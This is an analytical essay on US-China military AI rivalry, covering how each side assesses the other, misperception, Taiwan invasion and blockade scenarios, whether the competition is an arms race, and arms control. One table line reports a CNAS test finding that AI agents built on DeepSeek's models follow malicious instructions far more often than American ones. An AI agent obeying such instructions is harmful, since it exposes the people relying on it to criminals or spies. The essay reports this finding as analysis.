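According to Yuan, Chinese analysts worry most about their country's second-strike capability. They think American AI could help locate China's land-based launchers and missile submarines, which the United States could then attack with precise long-range weapons. Better missile defenses might then stop any surviving missiles. Chinese authors also hope that AI will let the PLA "overtake on the curve", a motor-racing phrase for passing a faster rival at a bend.

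Yuan's review has no stated rule for choosing sources, so it shows which arguments are made but not how common they are. It cites work published in the West for its judgment that China is rapidly narrowing the gap in military AI. The footnote to the claim that American military AI will undermine crisis stability and drive an arms race consists only of the words "Chinese sources here".

### What the American assessments rest on

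American officials publish more about China than Chinese officials publish about the United States, partly because Congress requires it. The Department of War issued its latest report on China's military in December 2025. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published its *Annual Threat Assessment* in March, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Red Lines* (2026) in June. All three reports mix claims about what Chinese systems can do with claims about what China wants.

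| Claim | Who makes it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| AI features on show at China's 2024 Zhuhai air show were either aspirational or modest | Department of War | Observed capability |
| A shortage of advanced chips constrained Chinese AI in 2024 | Department of War | Observed capability |
| AI agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions | CNAS | Observed capability, from a US government test |
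| China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027 | Department of War | Inferred intent, from the PLA's stated goals |
| China's leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 | U.S. Intelligence Community | Inferred intent, from undisclosed sources |
| China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030 | U.S. Intelligence Community | Inferred intent, matching a date in China's 2017 plan |
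| The Communist Party treats AI as an instrument of control and great-power competition | CNAS | Inferred intent, from the nature of the political system |

The Department of War's report describes China's intentions in much more alarming terms than its observed capabilities. The executive summary describes a strategy of "national total war" aimed at overcoming the United States, and on its own would suggest a far more automated PLA than the chapter on industry does. That chapter says the uncrewed systems China advertises as having AI still generally need people to program fixed targets in advance, steer them remotely or give them a lot of other input.

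The 2030 target date comes from China's 2017 plan, which Chinese officials drew up after studying American documents. In 2025 the US intelligence agencies said that China "almost certainly" had a strategy to displace the United States by 2030, according to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*. The 2026 assessment drops the "almost certainly". The word "displace" is American. The plan's goal is to make China the world's main center of AI innovation, which a reader could take as a threat or as ordinary ambition.

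CNAS's test result on DeepSeek is solid, but it isn't evidence of hostile intent. An agent that obeys malicious instructions is a badly secured product, and a criminal or an American spy could exploit it too. CNAS also argues that Washington should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. This makes sense for hacking, since a system that can break into a power company is dangerous even if a better one exists elsewhere. The argument is weaker for defense, because keeping an intruder out may depend on having the better system.

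Some important quantities, such as military spending, are hard to observe. The Department of War estimates that China's real military spending in 2024 was $304 billion to $377 billion, compared with an announced budget of $231 billion, and notes that China doesn't publish what it spends on buying weapons. *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, a December 2026 CBS News article, covered a defense consultancy's finding that China now spends more on equipment than the United States does. Without published figures, any such comparison depends heavily on the consultancy's assumptions.

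The assessments also go out of date quickly. The Department of War said that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap, but it was describing 2024, and the gap has since narrowed further and then widened again.

Some American specialists point to Chinese weaknesses as well as strengths. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, reads the Pentagon's evidence as showing both disruption and progress. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, ask whether the PLA is ready for battle and devote a chapter to exploiting its weaknesses. They interviewed sailors, pilots and soldiers from countries such as Japan, India and the Philippines who have encountered Chinese forces. "Peace disease" is the PLA's own term for complacency after decades without war.

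### Does each side think it is behind?

Chinese military writers mostly think China is behind in military AI, while American officials mostly think the United States is ahead but could lose its lead. The U.S. Intelligence Community says that U.S. leadership in AI gives the country a "first-mover advantage", and that other powers' progress is challenging it.

The two sides roughly agree about who leads today, but both fear the future. Hu feared that China might never catch up, while Americans fear that it will, and both fears are reasons to hurry. Neither side can observe the balance of 2040 yet, so better information is less likely to calm them than if they had simply misjudged the present balance.

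Opinion polls are of limited use here because they seldom cover views of the other country's weapons. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 3,605 American adults whether they saw China as a partner, competitor or enemy of the United States. A third chose "enemy", down from 42 percent the year before. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy asks Chinese respondents how favorably they view other countries, on a scale from 1 to 5. The United States scored 2.38 in 2025, up from 1.85 in 2024. Both publics became slightly less hostile over that year, but neither military slowed its AI programs.

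The two publics differ more over AI itself. In an Ipsos poll in April and May 2024, 83 percent of respondents in China agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos polls online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country as a whole. A year later, 80 percent of Americans told Gallup that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. American officials seem to fear losing a race more than the American public does.

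Poll results like these can shift within a year, so they are almost useless for predicting the 2040s. Young officers' beliefs may last longer. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that people draw lasting lessons from the big events of their early adulthood. A PLA cadet who was 20 when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol will be 49 in 2045, and may be a general.

### Why the estimates run high

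Overestimating a rival can be a sensible policy. If a planner thinks that being one missile short would do nine times as much harm as having one too many, the plan that does the least harm on average is to have enough missiles for nine out of ten possible cases, since 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. This mild form of worst-case planning usually means preparing for a stronger enemy than the real one.

When both sides build extra strength in case they have underestimated the other, they can drive each other into an arms race. Suppose each country has a strength of exactly 100, and each correctly estimates the other's at 100, with uncertainty that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. To match the other in nine cases out of ten, each needs a strength of about 126, so both build up to that. If the uncertainty stays at 20 percent, the next target is about 158, and after five rounds both are above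 300, even though each wanted only to be safe against the other and every best guess was right.

Better information can break this cycle. In 1957 American intelligence thought that the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. By September 1961, using satellite photographs, it estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers. Analysts can easily count missiles in the open from such photographs, but they can't use them to judge how well a targeting program works. Errors about AI may therefore last longer than the mistaken belief in a missile gap did, though that is a guess about the 2040s.

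Analysts also tend to assume that a rival thinks as they do, which intelligence officers call mirror-imaging. In September 1962, when Soviet nuclear missiles were already arriving in Cuba, American analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put such missiles there, partly because they thought the risk was foolish.

Many Chinese strategists read the White House reports of 2016 as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy. They may have assumed that the reports would steer policy for years, as a national plan does in China. But the reports came from an administration with three months left in office, and nothing obliged the next one to follow them.

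The RAND study may contain a milder case. It compared PLA journals with a list of dangers that Western specialists often discuss and noted which ones the journals left out. That is a fair way to find topics for talks, but it can suggest ignorance when China just divides the work differently.

Three researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology complain, in a 2025 paper listed in Morris, Gao and Cheng's *PLA Watch*, that warning analysts pay too much attention to what an adversary does and too little to how he thinks. They propose studying how the adversary sees his situation, what motivates him and how likely he is to act on his intentions.

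Another error, which Jervis thought very common, is to see the rival as more united than it is. People know about the quarrels and accidents behind their own government's decisions, but they see only the results of another government's decisions and mistake them for a plan.

According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, China's leaders have long believed that Washington is running a "coordinated effort" to contain their country. The Department of War reports that they see both American parties as committed to it. The PLA account that attacked Google likewise treated one company's policy as an act of the United States. US actions have been less coordinated, and less consistently aimed at containment, than this view assumes. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than the rules then allowed, and the Pentagon has spent much of 2026 in court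 against one of its own AI suppliers.

Americans make the same mistake about China. CNAS writes that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". Yet the same report describes Tencent, ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu fighting an "adoption war" against each other over the 2026 Spring Festival, with chatbots built into holiday cash giveaways. CNAS does have a point, because the party can force a Chinese company to cooperate far more easily than Washington can force an American one. But that doesn't mean Chinese companies all follow a single plan, and the PLA's trouble getting what it wants from industry suggests that the party's power over them has limits.

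### Do the authors mean it?

Chinese articles could mislead readers because censors may remove mentions of China's weaknesses, authors who want funding may exaggerate the American lead, and some articles may be meant for foreigners. Each problem leaves different traces, so readers can check for each one separately.

If censorship were the main problem, newspapers should be rosier than technical journals. Wang and colleagues found some sign of this. News stories featured AI in logistics and training, while the journals' ideas about faster decisions and cooperating drones appeared only as concepts, with no published results. But *PLA Daily* also ran warnings about AI "hallucinations", so censors evidently allow some bad news, perhaps on approved subjects. The PLA has an official phrase, the "five incapables", for things its officers do badly, such as judging a situation or handling surprises.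 An author who says that officers need more training is therefore repeating his superiors. Calling intelligentization a mistake would take more courage, because it is one of Xi's top priorities.

The desire for funding is a more serious problem. CSET found that Chinese experts often used the American lead to justify more research and investment. One of the most urgent passages in the Lancaster sample, which says that China "urgently needs to catch up", is by an employee of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that makes military electronics.

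A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the doubts of Li and Du deserve more weight than another call to catch up. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that an author does or does not believe China is behind. An author who believes it would write so 90 percent of the time, and one who doesn't would still write so 60 percent of the time because the claim attracts money. Reading the claim should then raise the reader's confidence that the author believes it from 50 to only 60 percent (0.9/(0.9 + 0.6)). If a claim wins the author nothing, and a believer would publish it 30 percent of the time and a non-believer 5 percent, reading it should raise that confidence from 50 to about 86 percent.

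Signaling to foreigners is easiest to see in official statements. After the Trump administration published its National Security Strategy in late 2025, a commentator in *PLA Daily* dismissed its talk of restraint as a cheaper form of hegemony. Days later, a spokesperson for the defense ministry, part of the same military establishment, hoped that Washington would meet China "halfway". Morris and colleagues noted that the commentator avoided the strategy's passages on Taiwan and the South China Sea. A Chinese-language paper on radar interference, by contrast, would be a poor way to signal to Washington.

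The PLA's published requests to companies provide an independent check on its journals. Both focus on finding and tracking targets, so the journals are probably a fair guide to the PLA's priorities. The requests can't show whether Chinese authors really think the United States is ahead. The best evidence that they do is that authors with different employers have expressed this view over many years, including some who call for caution rather than more funding.

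American documents need the same scrutiny. The U.S. Intelligence Community praises President Trump's border policy in the foreword to its assessment, so it plainly wrote with its superiors in mind. The Pentagon warned in its 2025 report on China's military that language models could help the PLA with hacking and propaganda. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) reports that the Pentagon had begun giving such models to its own staff the month it issued that warning.

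The Department of War also opens its report by saying that the United States does not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China". On the next page, it calls the PLA part of an ambition to displace the United States as the world's most powerful nation. The reassurance may well be sincere, but a Chinese analyst has no obvious reason to give it more weight than the passage that follows.

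## Is the rivalry a security dilemma or a conflict of aims?

Reassurance can do much more for two states that arm because they fear each other than for two states that want the same island. Jervis's theory suggests checking whether the new technology favors attack, whether the United States and China can each tell what the other's forces are for, and whether both mainly want to be safe. Many officials call the competition an arms race, which would be worrying if arms races lead to war.

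### Does the technology favor attack?

Cheap drones have made it very hard to take ground in Ukraine. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), drones threaten anyone who moves within 15 to 25 kilometers of the front, and neither army has been able to mass troops or heavy equipment within 30 kilometers of it. Since 2025 Russia has mostly attacked by sending one to three soldiers at a time to slip past Ukrainian positions. It took 22 months to capture the town of Pokrovsk. The Hoover Institution, which puts the danger zone at 20 to 50 kilometers, calls massed armored formations there "suicidal". Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that one reason is that an attacker has to gather forces, and drones overhead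 let the defender see where.

The advantage drones give the defender may not last. Russia gained an average of 9.8 square kilometers a day in the first four months of 2025 and only 2.9 in the same months of 2026. But in 2026 Ukraine began attacking with armored vehicles again, and in March some got 19 kilometers behind previously observed Russian positions. Ukraine had spent months destroying Russian air defenses and was using drones with a range of 150 kilometers to hit supply trucks far behind the front. The Institute for the Study of War expected such methods to work only until Russia adapted, and in May it thought neither side could yet break through. The institute also wants Ukraine's partners to send more help, which may incline it to see promise in these attacks. Drones mostly helped the defender in 2025 and were starting to help the attacker a year later, which is a good reason not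 to project either result into the 2040s.

Iran's drones have recently caused trouble for American and Gulf forces, which have plenty of advanced weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. Carnegie cites this to answer some Western soldiers and arms makers who think drones matter in Ukraine only because it lacks better weapons. It gives the example of Armin Papperger, head of the German arms company Rheinmetall, who made dismissive comments about Ukrainian drones in March 2026. The Iranian case shows that drones can hurt a strong military, but not that they could stop one from advancing.

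Surprise strikes are different because the attacker chooses the moment and can hit targets that cannot move or hide. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometers from the front, and launched them at parked bombers. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. In February 2022, about an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian military used. Satellites are vulnerable in the same way, as the US Air Force warned in its report on 2050.

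Such strikes reward whoever goes first, but they don't take territory. Russia failed to capture Kyiv, and Ukraine's raid did not move the front. So the technology of the mid-2020s makes conquest harder and a first strike more tempting. Jervis treated both as parts of the offense-defense balance, but here the first favors defense and the second favors offense.

### Invasion, blockade and defense across the Taiwan Strait

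Geography is the most reliable part of any forecast about a war in the Taiwan Strait, because the strait will still be about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest point in 2045. The effect of drones on such a war depends on which side has to cross it.

| Operation | Who must cross | Whom cheap drones help | Whom a surprise strike helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese invasion | Chinese troop ships | Taiwan | China, if it destroys Taiwan's launchers and nearby American bases |
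| Chinese blockade | Merchant ships and their escorts | Mostly China | Neither side much, since a blockade takes weeks or months |
| American defense of Taiwan | American ships and aircraft | China, near its own coast | Whoever strikes first |

An invasion fleet would be more exposed than an armored column in Ukraine, because a ship at 15 knots needs nearly five hours to cross the Taiwan Strait, while a vehicle at 30 kilometers an hour can cross a 25-kilometer danger zone in 50 minutes. A fleet also can't send its soldiers across in groups of three to avoid detection. The nearest real test is the Black Sea. Scharre says Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats there and sank or damaged several warships worth hundreds of millions. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley, two American scholars, want the Pentagon to take a similar approach and turn the strait into a "death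 trap".

The Black Sea is an imperfect guide to an invasion of Taiwan, because China has far more ships than Russia had there and would probably begin by bombing the places from which Taiwan could launch drones. Many of the small drones that dominate trench fighting in Ukraine also could not fly across the strait or do much damage to a large ship. But China would still have to protect many ships for weeks, because its army ashore would need supplies.

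In a blockade, China would be the side trying to stop movement, so it could use the same kinds of drones and missiles that would protect Taiwan from a landing. It would only have to make the trip too dangerous for merchant ships, which are large, slow and mostly unarmed. Taiwan imports more than 95 percent of its energy and stores only about two weeks' worth of natural gas, which generates nearly half its electricity.

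Taiwan could fight back with the same tools. After Russia withdrew from a grain-shipping deal in July 2023, Ukraine used drone boats and missiles to keep Russian warships away and reopened its ports to cargo ships. That approach works against a blockade by warships close to shore, but it would work less well against mines, missiles and long-range drones launched from the Chinese mainland.

American forces would have the farthest to travel. They depend on a few large bases in Japan and Guam, all within range of Chinese missiles, and in CSIS's war games most of the American aircraft lost were destroyed on the ground. China's best opening might therefore be a strike on runways, satellites and networks. The United States would do best to hit the invasion fleet while it was still loading in Chinese ports, so both sides would know that they could lose the war by waiting.

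Drones make Taiwan harder to conquer but easier to isolate. The vulnerability of bases and satellites gives both sides a reason to strike early. This assumes weapons similar to today's, and whether attackers will have found a way to counter drones by the 2040s is conjecture.

### Can observers tell what a technology is for?

American officials can learn little from a Chinese chip about whether it will train a chatbot or guide a missile. Kot (2025) argues in an Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, that officials look instead at the country that has the chip, considering how far its private companies must obey the state and how closely its civilian and military industries work together. When both ties are close, any civilian technology looks military to them.

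Kot tested this on American views of China using process tracing, which means following one case through time to see whether changes in the supposed cause lead to changes in the effect. The effect here is how threatening China's technology looked to Washington, which can't be measured directly, so Kot used the strictness of US export controls as a stand-in. Kot expected controls to tighten when China's companies and armed forces seemed closer to the state and to each other, and to loosen when they seemed further apart.

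Kot's periods fit the prediction. The table's last column adds the state of political relations, which Kot discusses but leaves out of the comparison.

| Period | How China's economy looked | US export controls | Political relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao | The state ran industry and put defense first | Total embargo until 1971 | Hostile after the Korean War, with a thaw from 1971 |
| Deng, Jiang and Hu | Private firms grew and arms factories turned to civilian goods | Looser | Partners against the Soviet Union, then increasingly wary after 1989 |
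| Xi | The party tightened its hold on firms and promoted "military-civil fusion" | Tighter | Rivals |

The middle period is the most informative. In the 1980s Washington wanted a stronger China to balance the Soviet Union and sold it torpedoes and artillery-locating radar, so it hardly mattered whether a buyer was military or civilian. After the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, the United States banned arms sales but kept selling dual-use technology to civilians. Rules from 1996 let American companies sell computers to China without a license up to a limit on computing power, which was more than three times as high for civilian buyers as for military ones.

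Under Xi that distinction broke down. The US Entity List names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese organizations listed for supplying the military rose from 132 to 712, an increase that made up 66 percent of all Chinese additions. In October 2022 Washington stopped trying to sort buyers one by one and restricted exports of advanced chips to all of China.

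Hostility alone could explain both the tighter export controls and the belief that every Chinese company serves the army. Kot acknowledges this and suggests comparing two periods with equal hostility but different views of China's economy. The 1990s come closest to allowing that comparison. Relations got worse, especially after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, yet controls kept loosening while Chinese companies seemed to be gaining independence. That supports the theory that the belief itself leads to tighter controls, though Kot also mentions that European firms would have sold China much the same goods, which gave Washington less reason to refuse.

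More recent evidence counts against Kot's argument. For example, President Trump offered to let China buy better Nvidia chips even though the party had not loosened its hold on Chinese companies. Export controls are also a rough measure of fear because Washington uses them as leverage in negotiations, as when it blacklisted Huawei during the 2019 trade talks. Kot studied only how the United States views China, so the thesis doesn't show whether China judges American companies in the same way.

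The ties between China's civilian companies and its military are real but hard to assess. In 2016, by official Chinese figures, fewer than 3.5 percent of the relevant civilian companies took part in military production. But private companies made up 61 percent of the known suppliers in a 2021 CSET study of the PLA's AI purchases. The phone maker Xiaomi sued after the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company, and the Pentagon took it off the list. If the Pentagon can't settle such cases with its own intelligence, outside observers are unlikely to. China has the same problem assessing the United States, where public and private institutions are even more entangled in defense work, according to scholarship that Kot cites.

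Neither country can reliably separate civilian AI from military AI in the other. They also can't easily tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, because a drone boat that could sink an invasion fleet could also enforce a blockade. This will probably still be true in the 2040s, because AI models are becoming more general.

### What China and the United States want

On Taiwan, the two governments have incompatible aims. Beijing wants to govern the island, and a 2005 Chinese law allows it to use force if it decides that peaceful unification is no longer possible. Xi calls unification a requirement of "national rejuvenation", which the party aims to complete by 2049. The United States takes no position on sovereignty over Taiwan but opposes settling the question by force. It sells Taiwan weapons, and US law makes it policy to maintain the capacity to resist the use of force against the island.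 Better information about each other's intentions would not remove this disagreement, which will become more urgent as Beijing's 2049 target approaches.

It is less clear whether the two countries' aims also conflict in the rest of East Asia. The United States has defense treaties with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines and keeps troops in the region. Stephen Walt, a prominent realist, thinks China would like to dominate Asia and use that position to revise the international order. Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's head of policy in 2025, has written that China could turn to the Philippines or Vietnam after Taiwan. If he is right, American concessions over Taiwan would only lead China to make its next demand sooner.

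Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, disagree. They used software to analyze 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, focusing on three phrases: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They concluded that China is a status quo power, more worried about its own stability than about running the world, and that it has limited aims, most of which go back at least to the nineteenth century and have not grown with its power. They think a hostile American military posture in the Pacific may create needless tension.

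The article's weakness is its evidence, which shows only what China says it wants, as Gruffydd-Jones (2026) points out in *The Challenges of Asking “What China Wants”*. *What Does China Want?*, a defense of the article in the newsletter Pekingnology, answers that Beijing teaches the same peaceful message to its own schoolchildren, which makes the message harder to contradict later. That is partly right, but governments get around this difficulty by calling their actions defensive. In 2015 Xi said that China did not intend to militarize the disputed Spratly Islands, and it later put missiles there. One reader of the newsletter objected, more persuasively, that past empires seldom announced that they wanted an empire. Official speeches would therefore sound much the same whether China had large ambitions or small ones.

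China's actions are better evidence, though they are mixed. China has settled most of its land borders, usually by compromise, and has not fought a major war since 1979. But it ignores a 2016 ruling that rejected its claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2025* says that China wants to "lead the reform of the global governance system" and places its officials in top jobs at international bodies. The report also criticizes China for blocking serious reform of the UN Security Council. Blocking reform looks more like the behavior of a state content with the current arrangement.

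Much of this disagreement is about what "revisionist" means. Kang and colleagues count Taiwan among the places that the rest of the region has agreed are Chinese, so they do not consider China revisionist for wanting it. But the People's Republic has never governed Taiwan, and neighbors that formally accept its claim have not agreed that it may take the island by force. Even if China wants nothing else, it is revisionist about Taiwan by the usual definition.

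The United States, too, is doing more than defending the status quo. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland and the Panama Canal. American export controls are also meant to change where the world economy is heading, by slowing shifts in the balance of power that trade would otherwise bring. Washington says the controls are aimed only at China's military, but one analyst Kot quotes thought the 2022 rules were designed to "openly block China's path to become an advanced economic peer".

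Qi, a scholar at Peking University, argues that military AI has put the United States and China in a position worse than a security dilemma, because neither is merely defending the status quo and each hopes to use the technology to change it in its favor. This usefully corrects the view that the whole rivalry is a misunderstanding. But frightened states also want an advantage, so wanting one does not prove ambition. Qi also writes that both sides accelerate because they fear falling behind, which is how a security dilemma works.

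The United States and China therefore want more than security. Their aims conflict over Taiwan, and they may have a wider conflict over who leads in Asia. Nobody can know whether gaining Taiwan would satisfy China.

### How a conflict of aims can include a security dilemma

A state that arms to pursue one aim can also frighten states that aren't in its way. China builds missiles and landing ships partly so that it can take Taiwan. The missiles can also reach Japan, which arms itself in response, whatever China intends toward it. The United States prepares to defend Taiwan with weapons that could hit targets deep inside China, so Beijing has to worry that they might be used for more than that. The conflict of aims over Taiwan is real, but many of the fears it produces could be mistaken.

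The same thing happens in economics. China has tried to reduce its dependence on foreign markets and suppliers, as Perry World House's *The Defensive Aggressor* describes, while presenting itself abroad as the predictable defender of globalization. Being harder to sanction makes China safer but also harder to deter, so an American planner has reason to worry even if China's only motive is self-protection.

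A simple model shows how the two causes combine. Suppose each country wants 10 units of arms because of Taiwan, plus a fraction *k* of its rival's arms. If both have the same amount *x*, then *x* = 10 + *kx*, so *x* = 10/(1 − *k*).

| | Arms wanted because of Taiwan | Reaction to the rival (*k*) | Arms on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict and strong fear | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Conflict and milder fear | 10 | 0.25 | 13.3 |
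| Conflict without fear | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Half the conflict, strong fear | 5 | 0.5 | 10 |

Reassurance can lower *k*, but even perfect reassurance leaves 10 units on each side. Easing the quarrel over Taiwan removes both the arms that each side wanted because of it and the other side's reaction to those arms. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *k* for the United States and China. Still, the model explains why reassurance can help even when aims conflict, and why hotlines and inspections alone will not end the competition.

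### Is it an arms race?

Lawfare quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "speed wins". Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that it is not an arms race, using a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. Under that definition, two or more countries of roughly comparable strength must be increasing military spending at an abnormal rate because of competition with each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25 percent.

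Scharre has two objections. The first is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon, and its biggest effects may be on the civilian economy. The second is that AI takes up very little of the military budget. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or 0.7 percent of the total. In the 2025 interview, Scharre put the share at about 1 percent and said the two countries were competing to put AI to use, not to outspend each other on it.

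The point about general-purpose technology is widely accepted. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, but accept that the competition could include an arms race in military uses. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* makes the related argument that companies develop AI for profit and the leading ones are not building weapons. This argument is weaker now that several of them sell their models to the Pentagon, though weapons remain a small part of their business.

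Kot defends "arms race" as a metaphor for countries that compete because each fears falling behind. Used that way, the term is hard to refute, but it adds little to "security dilemma", the label Scharre prefers.

The argument about spending has a gap, because Wallace's test measures growth in the whole military budget, and that growth could stay below the threshold of 10 percent a year for years while an arms race built up in one small part. Suppose AI is 1 percent of a military budget in 2025 and grows by 25 percent a year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. The whole budget would at first grow by about 3.2 percent a year, well within the normal range. By 2040 AI would be 16 percent of the budget, and total growth would be 6.4 percent. By 2045 AI would be 33 percent, and total growth would be just over the threshold. Few items can grow that fast for 20 years, so this is an illustration,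 not a forecast.

Budgets could also cross the threshold for reasons other than AI. China's announced military budget grew by 7.2 percent in 2025, which is fast but not abnormal by this standard. In January 2026 Trump called for an American defense budget of $1.5 trillion in 2027, up from about $1 trillion. That increase would far exceed Wallace's threshold for one year, but an arms race requires both countries to exceed it.

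On current figures, competition in military AI is not an arms race in Wallace's sense. Scharre thinks it can be dangerous anyway. If one side speeds up its decisions by handing them to machines, the other may have to do the same, and both could end up with less control and no advantage. He compares this to the First World War, when Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. The weapons increased suffering on both sides without giving either much advantage.

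Haste can also lead armed forces to field weapons before they are safe. The American V-22 aircraft program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous kind of airflow around its rotors, and in April 2000 that airflow caused a crash that killed 19 people. The program was rushing to meet a funding deadline rather than to beat a rival, but an arms race would give armed forces another reason to skip tests.

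### Do arms races cause wars?

Wallace studied 99 serious disputes involving major powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 (82 percent) escalated to war. Of the other 71, only three did. Critics objected that his measure of an arms race was flawed and that pairs of countries from the two world wars dominated the sample. Susan Sample therefore repeated the test with arms race measures from two other researchers, Diehl and Horn. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, she found that arming and escalation were still correlated whichever measure or set of disputes she used, and that leaving out the controversial world war cases made little difference.

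The correlation between arms buildups and war does not show that buildups cause war, since governments that expect a war arm for it. Long rivalries could also cause both. Sample later found that buildups made escalation more likely inside and outside such rivalries, but other researchers dispute this. Nioutsikos, who studies the motives behind arms races, writes that the debate "seems to have reached a stalemate".

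*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) used data on 161 countries over 75 years and found that higher military spending had no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run and slightly reduced it later. A 12 percent increase in spending was associated with a 2 percent lower chance of conflict ten years later, which is only about half a percentage point because countries in the sample were in conflict 26 percent of the time. Countries also arm when they expect trouble, so spending could reduce the risk somewhat more than estimated.

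That average is of little use for judging the United States and China because it comes almost entirely from civil wars. For wars between states, the study found no clear effect. Higher spending was associated with less conflict for democracies and slightly more for autocracies. For pairs of countries, higher joint spending did not significantly change the risk of direct conflict. It reduced the risk only when the researchers also counted indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies, and that result is based on 61 conflicts. They also found that higher spending makes wars deadlier.

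These findings may not contradict each other. Wallace and Sample studied which disputes became wars, while Benmelech and Monteiro studied how often countries were in conflict at all. Arming could discourage a rival from starting a dispute and still make any dispute that does start more dangerous. If so, the main danger of a US-China buildup is an unplanned crisis.

Arming may sometimes be a state's best choice even if it raises the risk of war. Glaser's *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* separates buildups that a state's situation requires from those that leave it worse off than restraint would. The harder situations in his later work include those of a declining state facing a rising one and a leading state whose weapons new technology has made obsolete. Many American planners would recognize both, because cheap drones threaten expensive ships and China is catching up in much else. To justify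 a buildup, they would need to show that restraint would leave the United States less safe, and Chinese purchases alone don't show that.

### Which of Jervis's four situations is it?

Neither side can tell whether the other's AI is meant for attack or defense. Which of the two has the advantage depends on what a country is trying to do. In the opening hours of a war, attack has the advantage because satellites, networks and crowded air bases are exposed, and the rivalry resembles the severe security dilemma of Europe before 1914. Defense has the advantage if the goal is to land an army on Taiwan and keep it there, so the dilemma is milder. A blockade is harder to classify because weapons that are good at stopping movement would help the side that wants to change the status quo.

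Successful drone attacks could mislead a government in the 2040s as badly as faith in the offensive misled the leaders of 1914. After watching drones cripple an air base in minutes, it might expect an island to fall as quickly. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect smaller wars to speed up military AI competition by showing what the technology can do. The great powers could also draw the wrong lesson from those wars if the most spectacular attacks do not decide the outcome.

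Jervis's four situations assume that both states want safety, which only partly describes the dispute over Taiwan. Hardened shelters, aircraft spread over many small airfields and fleets of thousands of cheap satellites would reassure China if it were only afraid and discourage it if it wanted to attack, because they make a first strike less rewarding and threaten nobody by themselves. The planned growth in satellites could provide part of this protection by 2040 if a single cyberattack can't shut down a whole fleet.

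## What has happened to the institutions that managed the rivalry?

Treaties and hotlines require the agreement of both sides, unlike defensive measures such as hardening air bases. The United States and the Soviet Union built a system of both during the Cold War, but most of the treaties have since ended. China was hardly ever part of that system, so its decline matters less to the US-China rivalry than it may seem. China's own arrangements with the United States are newer and weaker. China cut off several of them in 2022, the two governments later restored them, and in 2026 they agreed to add new ones for AI.

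### What a hotline or a treaty can do

Some institutions only carry messages. During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters, so in 1963 the superpowers set up a direct teletype link. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American jets flying toward the ship were going to help it. Soviet officers might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining Israel's war against Egypt. Hotlines and advance notice of military exercises are confidence-building measures, which lower the risk that one side misreads the other's actions but don't limit weapons.

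Treaties can also set limits and make cheating easier to detect. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. They had to exchange data on their forces twice a year, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. In some of these, inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. No court could punish violations, but inspections gave each side a good chance of noticing them in time to respond.

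The stag hunt in which betrayal would destroy state A shows how much that chance is worth. A's payoff was 4 if both sides held back, 3 if only A armed, 2 if both armed and −5 if only B armed. Let *c* be the chance that inspectors catch B arming early enough for A to arm too. Early detection raises A's payoff from −5 to 2. If B holds back with probability *p*, A's average payoff is 4*p* + (1 − *p*)(7*c* − 5) from holding back and 2 + *p* from arming. Holding back is better when *p* is greater than 7(1 − *c*)/(8 − 7*c*).

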